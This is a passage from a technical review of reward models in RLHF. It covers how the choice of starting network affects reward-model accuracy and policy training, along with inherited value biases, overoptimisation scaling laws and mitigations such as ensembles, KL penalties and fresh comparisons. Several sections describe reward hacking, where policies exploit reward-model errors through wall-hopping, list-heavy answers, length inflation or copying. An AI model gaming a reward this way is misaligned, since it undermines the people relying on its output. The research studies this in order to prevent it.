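| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 61.7 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Base | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

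In both families, the reward model that started from the purely pretrained network scored lowest, by at least three points. This differs from OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT, and suggests that training a policy can add features that are useful for judging answers. The starting network's strengths also carried over to the reward model. Qwen models are good at maths, and the reward model from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on maths, compared with 69.9 for one from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct.

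The half-point differences between the three Tulu versions mean little, because each figure is the best of several training runs. The last two versions had already trained on many of the same comparisons during DPO.

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for models that handle both images and text. With the same training data, a reward model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 80.2 on three image benchmarks and 63.0 on two text benchmarks, while one from InternVL3-8B averaged 72.1 on the image benchmarks and 76.8 on the text benchmarks. So the best starting network depends on what the reward model has to judge.

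### Training one policy with 17 reward models

These scores measure how well a reward model judges a fixed set of answers. Malik and colleagues also tested how well reward models train a policy, using 17 of them for reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm for language models. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B after imitation learning. They chose reward models that split text into the same tokens as this policy, which ruled out Qwen.

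The comparisons came from two collections. The Tulu collection has 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o and includes answers written by the starting policy. The Skywork collection has 80,000 comparisons selected from existing datasets. The reinforcement learning prompts came from the Tulu collection.

In the table, "best of 16" is the average test score when the starting policy writes 16 answers to each question and the reward model picks one. The last column is the trained policy's average score on nine tests. The two averages cover different sets of tests, so they can't be compared.

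| Reward model's starting network | Comparisons | Number of reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with preferences reversed | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
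| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The starting policy scored 54.1 on the nine tests. The nine reward models in the first row raised this by 5.4 to 6.6 points, although their benchmark scores differed by up to 19 points. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores but raised the policy's score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. One of them brought it to 56.4, the same score the policy reached with a reward model that Malik and colleagues had deliberately made worse with reversed preferences.

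Some of the reward models differ only in their starting network. When the reward models were trained on both collections, with the same learning rate and one pass through the data, the policy scored 60.4 with a Tulu-based reward model and 54.5 and 55.8 with two Llama-based ones. When they were trained on the Tulu collection alone, the policy scored 59.5 and 60.3 with two Tulu-based reward models and 56.4 with a Llama-based one. Starting from Llama Instruct instead of Tulu therefore lowered the policy's score by between three and six points. This is much more direct evidence than the video-game study provides that the reward model's starting network affects the trained policy.

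The match did not have to be exact. Two of the reward models in the first row started from the version of Tulu already trained with reinforcement learning, and they trained the policy about as well as the others.

Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model, but the reward models built on Llama Instruct were slightly better at recognising factual errors. The difference must come from the training each network received after pretraining, so Meta's argument about shared knowledge doesn't explain it.

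The reward models trained only on Skywork comparisons also did worse, even though they started from the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the Skywork prompts and those used in reinforcement learning. But the Skywork collection is also less than a third the size of the Tulu collection and has different answers, so the prompts may not be the whole explanation.

### Why picking answers gave the opposite result

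Of the 17 reward models, those based on Llama were the best at picking answers but among the worst at training the policy. The benchmark average predicted how well a reward model picked answers, with a correlation of 0.87 with the best-of-16 result across 113 reward models.

One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning moves the policy further from its starting behaviour than best-of-16 sampling does. Picking the best of 16 answers can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so the starting policy might plausibly have written whichever answer is picked, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. The Llama-based reward models may have judged the starting policy's answers well but become unreliable as the policy changed. If so, the result would support the idea that a reward model built from the policy makes fewer errors on out-of-distribution inputs. Measuring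 each reward model's accuracy on the trained policies' answers would test this.

Another possibility is that the reward models ranked the answers correctly, which is enough for picking one, but the gaps between the scores were the wrong size for reinforcement learning. If a reward model scores the policy's answers nearly equally, the gaps may be too small to outweigh the KL penalty. Malik and colleagues repeated the training with a weaker penalty, 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the Llama-based reward models still did worse. However, this change is equivalent to multiplying every score by only about 1.5, and reward models can differ in scale by more than that.

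A third explanation is that reward models favour text from their own starting network. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had many reward models rank them. Each reward model tended to rank answers from its own starting network, or a close relative, higher than other reward models did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it appeared with both collections of comparisons.

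A Tulu-based reward model may therefore give the policy a small bonus for continuing to write like Tulu. The bonus would work somewhat like an extra KL penalty, making unfamiliar behaviour less common even if the reward model is no better at judging that behaviour. A Llama-based reward model might instead pull the policy towards Llama's style.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers trained only one policy. If Llama-based reward models were bad at training any policy, the results would look the same. To rule this out, the researchers would have to train a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model to see whether the Llama-based ones did better.

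The results also provide little evidence about out-of-distribution behaviour, because the nine tests measure ability, and an agent can solve a maths problem correctly while doing something strange. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each training run, so a policy that improved and then began to exploit the reward model would keep its highest score. The reported scores could therefore hide this exploitation.

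### The same reward models with different policies

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained four policies from three families with the same set of reward models to test a new method called POLAR. Their results also provide a rough check of whether matching matters. The table shows how many points each reward model added to the policy's average on 20 benchmarks.

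| Reward model | Family of its starting network | InternLM3 8B policy | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy | Qwen2.5 32B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | InternLM | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | InternLM | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | Llama | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | Gemma | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| POLAR-7B | InternLM | 6.7 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

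The two ordinary InternLM reward models helped the InternLM policy most, as we would expect if matching matters. The Llama-based reward model does not fit this pattern, because it helped the smaller Qwen policy slightly more than the Llama policy, and the Gemma-based reward model helped the Llama policy at least as much.

These figures suggest that the large effect of matching in the Tulu experiment is not a general rule, because a consistent gain of three to six points should be visible here. The check is crude, though, because the policies had different amounts of room to improve and the reward models differed in size and training data. All four policies had also been through their developers' full training, whereas Malik and colleagues' policy had only been through imitation learning.

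POLAR-7B did much better than the other reward models in the table on all four policies, even though three of the policies came from other families. Its starting network was an InternLM2.5 model, which Dou and colleagues first trained to tell policies apart. They collected answers from many language models and arranged them in threes, with two answers, $A_1$ and $A_2$, from one model and a third, $B$, from another. The loss is

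$$L = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, A_1, A_2) - r(x, A_1, B)\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, but each score now depends on two answers, a reference and a candidate. The reward model learns to give a candidate a higher score if it comes from the same policy as the reference. No human judgement is needed, so the training data can be very large.

In the next stage, people rank three answers to the same prompt. The best one becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. During reinforcement learning, each prompt comes with a reference answer written by a person or a strong language model, and the policy receives more reward for answers that the reward model rates as closer to the reference.

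The comparison between POLAR and ordinary reward models is uneven because POLAR has a reference answer, an example of a good answer, for every prompt. Dou and colleagues therefore removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the resulting average scores for the InternLM3 policy, which scored 56.5 before reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
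|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without reference answers | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| With reference answers and training to tell policies apart | 62.6 | 63.2 |

The last two rows use the same human judgements but start the human-judgement stage from different networks. Extra training of the starting network on a task close to the reward model's eventual job added 3.2 points for the smaller reward model and 2.4 for the larger one. The starting network can therefore matter a lot even when it isn't the policy, though the extra training also took more data and computing power.

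The reference answers alone do not explain the improvement. When the researchers trained the InternLM3 policy to imitate them directly, its average stayed at 56.4.

Dou and colleagues also found, as Malik and colleagues had, that a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences was a poor guide to how well it trained policies. Their reward models that had not been trained to tell policies apart were still competitive at predicting preferences but trained noticeably worse policies. The two sizes of POLAR predicted preferences about equally well, yet the Llama policy reached 56.3 when trained with the larger one and 52.7 with the smaller.

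Because POLAR rewards similarity to a reference, it might discourage strange behaviour more directly than an ordinary reward model. In the island game, if the reference were a run along the path to the left exit, a run that hopped along the wall would look different and might score lower. A clever shortcut that the designer would have liked might also score lower. The benchmarks measure ability, so they don't show how often POLAR gives either kind of run a lower score.

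### Values inherited from the starting network

A reward model can also inherit unintended preferences. Christian and colleagues had reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, ranked the answers very differently. The Gemma-based one scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based one variations of "Freedom".

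To measure this more systematically, the researchers used a list of words that psychologists sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties to other people. They asked ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst.

Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did as answers to the positive questions, and lower as answers to the negative ones. The difference was moderate. The ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. The top ten for the Llama-based models included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so these models also favoured communion words overall, but less strongly.

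The researchers traced the difference back to the language models themselves. Gemma and Llama already assigned different probabilities to these words after pretraining, before any instruction training. The researchers also treated the difference between two language models as an implicit reward. For a word with probability $p$ under Gemma and $q$ under Llama, they computed

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

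The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the result. Out of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest value and "Love" had the second lowest, after a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

The ten existing reward models differed in their training as well as their starting networks, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons, loss and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest early in training. With 77,000 Skywork comparisons, it narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same.

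Training on more data narrowed the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. With subsets of another collection, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to bring the two close together, far more than the 64,832 in Stiennon and colleagues' entire summarisation dataset. Even then, both still differed from a Qwen-based reward model, which leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one.

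The reward models that Yang and colleagues trained with an added text loss still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. As an explanation, Christian and colleagues suggest that the text loss may preserve unwanted preferences along with useful features, but they did not test this separately.

The training comparisons probably included few examples similar to the test's one-word answers to vague questions. The results are therefore more relevant to out-of-distribution inputs, where the comparisons give little guidance and the starting network has more influence over the score. That influence may have nothing to do with what the raters want. The figure of 100,000 comparisons is less general because it comes from small models trained with LoRA and covers only one pair of values. Training all the weights might have removed the bias sooner.

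These results suggest a disadvantage of starting the reward model from the policy. Both networks then inherit the same biases, and a KL penalty also keeps the policy close to them. If Llama is biased too far toward freedom, a Llama-based reward model is unlikely to correct a Llama policy unless the comparisons explicitly correct for this. A reward model from another family would also have biases, but different ones.

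### Agents facing unfamiliar tasks

The results above concern single answers. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that take many steps to do tasks such as shopping on a website or moving objects around a simulated house described in text. It trained a reward model on three kinds of task and tested it on those and six others.

AgentRM has a scalar head, but it does not use the Bradley-Terry model or human comparisons. The researchers first trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to imitate a set of expert runs. They then had the resulting policy explore each training task many times, and arranged its runs in a tree that branched wherever the policy tried different actions. The value of each point in the tree is the average final score of the runs that continued from there. They trained the reward model to predict these values by minimising squared error.

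AgentRM is therefore closer to a value function than to an RLHF reward model. Xia and colleagues had the original Llama model, without the imitation training, attempt each task five times, then used AgentRM to pick one of the five complete runs.

The overall score on the nine tasks rose from 52.7 for a single attempt to 61.5. Scores improved on five of the six unfamiliar tasks. The score rose from 52 to 80 in a maze and from 52.1 to 70.6 in BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks, but fell from 37.7 to 33.3 on a set of planning puzzles. Having five attempts was not enough by itself, since the overall score was 52.1 when an untrained language model picked the best one.

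They also compared training a reward model with training the policy. A policy trained only on web shopping improved by 3.6 points on shopping but lost 34 and 44 points on the other two training tasks. A reward model trained only on shopping improved the selected runs by 9 points on shopping, and by 6 and 16 points on the other two. Across all six tests on a task other than the one used for training, training the policy lowered the score by 8 to 44 points, while training a reward model changed it by between −2 and +16 points.

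Xia and colleagues suggest that training a policy raises the probability of the action words it has seen and lowers that of others, while training a score depends less on the wording. This resembles the explanation for why implicit rewards can generalise poorly. An implicit reward model did worse in their tests, raising the overall score only to 54.7, but it learned from the final scores of whole runs, not from the values in the tree.

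The comparison also favours the reward model because picking among five runs leaves the policy unchanged, so even a useless reward model would return an ordinary run. But training on one task can damage the policy, for example by teaching it commands that don't exist elsewhere.

AgentRM improved policies other than the one that produced its training data. It raised the score of the much larger Llama 3 70B from 62.4 to 74.9, and that of AgentGen, an agent trained on artificially generated tasks, from 38.6 to 44.4. The reward model therefore did not need to match the policy exactly, although the AgentGen policy that Xia and colleagues tested also came from Llama 3 8B.

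But the experiments compare kinds of reward model, not starting networks, and in all of them AgentRM only chose between actions or runs that the policy had already proposed. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the mismatched reward models also chose well, and their weakness appeared only in reinforcement learning. We therefore can't infer from AgentRM's success on unfamiliar tasks how an agent would behave if it trained against AgentRM's scores.

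## What happens when the policy is trained against the reward model

Liu and colleagues ask what a reward model's good fit to human comparisons guarantees once a policy is trained to maximize its score. The claim that a policy-based reward model reduces strange behaviour depends on the assumption that a reward model with fewer errors also gives the policy less to exploit.

### How selection finds errors

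Suppose the true quality of the character's runs is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0. If the error also has a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring run out of 100 has an average score of 3.5 but an average true quality of only 1.8, because the top run is usually both better than average and scored too high. If the error's standard deviation is 0.5, the average top score falls to 2.8 and the run's average true quality rises to 2.2.

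Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality and error both average zero,

$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

When quality and error have equal variances, half of the score reflects quality on average. When the error's standard deviation is half that of quality, four fifths does. If all errors were like this, the assumption would hold, smaller errors would always give better runs, and stronger selection would never lower quality. The rule is exact when quality and error are both normal, and approximate when quality is normal and the errors stay within narrow limits.

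Training against the reward model can fail when the model's errors are rare but large. Suppose the score is exact except in one run out of 1,000, where the character hops along a wall and the reward model adds 10 points. These runs are otherwise as good or bad as any others.

| Error in the score | Best of 100: score | Best of 100: true quality | Best of 10,000: score | Best of 10,000: true quality |
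|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, spread 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Normal, spread 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 10 points added to one run in 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 1.5 |

The wall-hopping error has a standard deviation of 0.32, the smallest in the table, and does no more harm than the others when the reward model picks from 100 runs. But 10,000 runs include about ten with wall-hopping, and one of those almost always gets the top score. Quality then falls while the score rises sharply, which is overoptimisation. A reward model with a smaller typical error can therefore produce an agent that performs worse and behaves more strangely.

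The rule also assumes that the reward model's errors are unrelated to what the policy tends to do. Suppose the policy learned wall-hopping from human players, and a reward model built from the same network overrates it. If the policy hops in one run out of 20, the run that the reward model scores highest out of 100 has a true quality of only about 1.1. Starting the reward model from the policy could make its errors smaller on average, but it could also make the reward model more likely to overrate what the policy already tends to do.

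### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in 2022 with language models from the GPT-3 series. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used these labels to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

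The gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score climbed. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score followed these curves, the first for picking the best of $n$ answers and the second for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly further optimisation undoes it. The second curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the gold score peaks at 3.1 when $d = 10$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 moves the peak to 5.0 at $d = 20$, so a slightly more robust reward model can support much more training. The researchers chose the first formula using data on up to 1,000 answers,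 and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less, though the researchers tested only two sizes. The larger policy, with six billion parameters, gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

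The researchers found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on new comparisons hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size and training data. If the same were true regardless of the starting network, starting from the policy's weights would help only to the extent that it lowered this loss. But they did not test starting networks of the same size and different origins.

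Gao and colleagues expect that out-of-distribution inputs cause most of the fall in the gold score. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy would keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They also warn that the gold and proxy models may make similar errors, in which case the gold score would not show some of the overoptimisation that people would notice.

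### Which reward model suits which policy

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* that training depends on the reward variance as well as the reward model's accuracy. Reward variance measures how much the scores differ among answers the policy is likely to give. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit is ten times larger.

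A reward model's scores can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Suppose the character can reach the left exit by a path or by jumping off a ledge, and both routes are equally good. One reward model gives points only for the path, and another only for the ledge. The ledge model gives nearly the same score to every run of a character that hardly ever jumps, so that character learns slowly. A character that often jumps learns quickly from the ledge model and slowly from the path model. The paper's proof uses this kind of construction to show that two equally good initial policies can need different reward models.

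The proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer separately, which is not true of a neural network. In experiments, the researchers trained Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against four public reward models, and the best reward model again depended on the policy. Scores from a reward model built on Gemma 2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised those scores the most, but it was too inaccurate, so the policies trained against it did not give the best answers. The four reward models differed in size and training data as well as in starting network.

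This is a reason to match the reward model to the policy, and it may help explain why the Tulu policy did poorly when trained against the reward models built on Llama. But a good match here means that the scores separate the answers the policy already gives, which shared weights do not guarantee. The theorem also covers only how fast the policy improves, not how strangely it behaves.

A second experiment in the paper is more relevant to shared weights. The initial policy was a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained by imitation, and five reward models started from that network. They differed only in the share of prompts whose comparisons used the policy's own answers. The reward model with a 100% share was more accurate on the policy's answers than the one with a 0% share (66.0% versus 58.7%), and its reward variance was twice as high.

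Razin and colleagues report that reward models with low accuracy on the policy's own answers tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors. With long enough training, the true quality of the policy's answers could fall. Starting the reward model from the policy therefore does not prevent overoptimisation by itself.

### Rewards that fail with a new agent

An agent can behave well even if its reward model is wrong about situations the agent never encounters. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by training a reward model alongside one agent, freezing the reward model, and using it to train a new agent from random weights.

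In their first test, a simulated robot had to run. With the same number of comparisons, giving the original agent more practice between rounds of comparisons made it a better runner but made the new agents worse. The researchers suggest that after more practice, most of the compared clips showed good running, so the reward model learned little about a beginner's clumsy movements.

A second test used a small grid with two rooms and a true reward for staying in one of them. The original agents seldom visited the other room, and the reward model sometimes wrongly gave it a high reward. Some new agents did better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost no reward. Averaging the rewards of five networks removed these failures but made little difference to the original agents. Both tests used computer-generated preferences and simple goals, so they show that the problem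 can occur but not how common it is.

A policy trained by imitation is less exposed to this problem than an agent with random weights, because it starts out behaving sensibly. But given this result, the success of the game agent that learned to reach its exit shows only that the reward model worked on the runs that came up during training, so we can't tell from it how the reward model would score the runs of a very different policy.

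### Holding the policy back

The KL penalty leaves the reward model's errors in place, but penalizes the policy more for reaching those far from the reference policy's behaviour. It also discourages large changes that would be real improvements, a drawback that *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stresses.

When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

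*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a similar set-up but reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

They then tried ensembles of five reward models, which differed only in their random scalar heads and the order of their training data. The policy received either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both versions prevented overoptimisation with a KL penalty of only 0.01 and no notable loss of quality. Without a KL penalty, the ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

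Taking the lowest score helps only if at least one of the five reward models scores wall-hopping correctly. In *Helping or Herding* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained policies against ensembles, tracked how their outputs changed, and found several changes that every member of each ensemble wrongly rewarded. Lists made up about 8% of the answers that people had compared, but about half of the assistant's answers after training. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

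These counts directly measure out-of-distribution behaviour. They also show that agreement between reward models is weak evidence that a score is right, especially when the policy's answers are far from the training data.

Engineers can also limit the policy by training only its last layer. Jelley and colleagues did this in the video game, but they report no comparison with a fully trained policy, and this remedy has the least evidence of those considered here. Training the last layer alone can still make the character press one button almost all the time, so the restriction limits what the policy can learn more than how far its action probabilities can move.

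The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues for both limiting the policy and changing the reward, because limiting the policy does not fix an unreliable reward. Coste and colleagues' results support this, since the ensemble and a weak KL penalty together did better than either alone.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

New comparisons of the current policy's runs can correct the reward model where it has begun to fail. The main human evidence comes from a summarisation experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, in which judges preferred the policy trained with fresh labels. On news articles, that policy's summaries also scored higher on an automatic measure of overlap with human-written ones, but the researchers warn that this gap may be largely noise because results varied considerably between training runs.

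Fresh labels did not correct the raters' own shortcuts. The policy trained this way copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate and was easy for raters to check, and they preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts. Starting from a policy that had first imitated human summaries reduced copying to 6% for Reddit posts and 30% for news articles.

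In the tower-building experiment in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the agents improved after each of the two rounds. But the second reward model learned from the episodes of both rounds, so it had more than twice as much data as the first. The second improvement may have come from more data, newer data, or both.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) separated these two effects in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds with small Pythia models and a larger gold model in place of people. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. In later rounds, reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons prevented this collapse. They had no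 more data than the first reward model, so fresh comparisons helped even without a larger dataset.

Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked better still. This fits McKinney and colleagues' explanation, because the older comparisons still train the reward model on behaviour that the policy no longer produces. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

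The paper also gives advice about "initialisation", meaning the policy's starting point in each round, not the reward model's. Returning to the fine-tuned policy every time was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover once they had overoptimised. The reward model started from the same pretrained network in every round, with a new random head, so Wolf and colleagues did not test whether the choice of that network matters.

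### Changing only the starting network

A researcher could test the claim directly by training agents against reward models that differ only in their starting network, then counting how often each agent behaves strangely. The comparisons, KL penalty, trainable layers and timing of new labels would have to be the same for every agent.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models for every task. For each task, the policy always started from the same model. On unseen pairs of summaries from the same source as the training data, reward models of the same size differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Disagreement between reward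 models grew during reinforcement learning, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

Reward models built from the same pretrained network also tended to overrate the outputs that the others scored highest. An ensemble built from five different pretrained networks therefore worked better than an ensemble built from one. With the largest reward models, the summary picked from 64 candidates beat the initial policy's summary 90.0% of the time with the five-network ensemble, 87.3% with the one-network ensemble, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

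This is good evidence that the starting network shapes a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, even when it makes no visible difference on familiar ones. But none of these reward models started from the policy, and the benefit came from using several different starting networks. Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models only with one another, so their results cannot show whether a policy and a reward model that start from the same network share errors.

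Coste and colleagues' largest reward model happened to come from the same Pythia network as the policy, and both had been trained to imitate the same demonstrations. Ensembles still improved on a single reward model of this kind, which suggests that it had errors the policy could exploit. Their other reward models came from much smaller networks, so any difference between those and the largest one could be due to size.

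*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) feeds the policy's current features into the reward model's head during reinforcement learning. After each policy update, the method trains the head on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. This needs no new human labels, but the reward model learns partly from its own scores.

The researchers trained a Llama 3 8B policy and measured how often its answers beat a standard set, after adjusting for length.

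| Reward model during training | Adjusted win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4 |
| Updated head, without the policy's features | 31.0 |
| Updated head, with the policy's features | 34.5 |
| Updated head, with random noise in place of the features | 25.4 |

The policy's current features clearly helped. The policy moved further from its starting point than with the fixed reward model, but its answers were better and slightly shorter. The method also improved a Qwen policy, although the reward model was built on Llama. The reward model started from the same network in every row of the table, so Huang and colleagues provide evidence for giving a reward model current information about the policy as it changes, which is different from copying the policy's weights once at the start.

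Malik and colleagues varied whether the reward model started from the policy, and Eisenstein and colleagues counted strange habits. A direct test would do both in one study, and none has yet.
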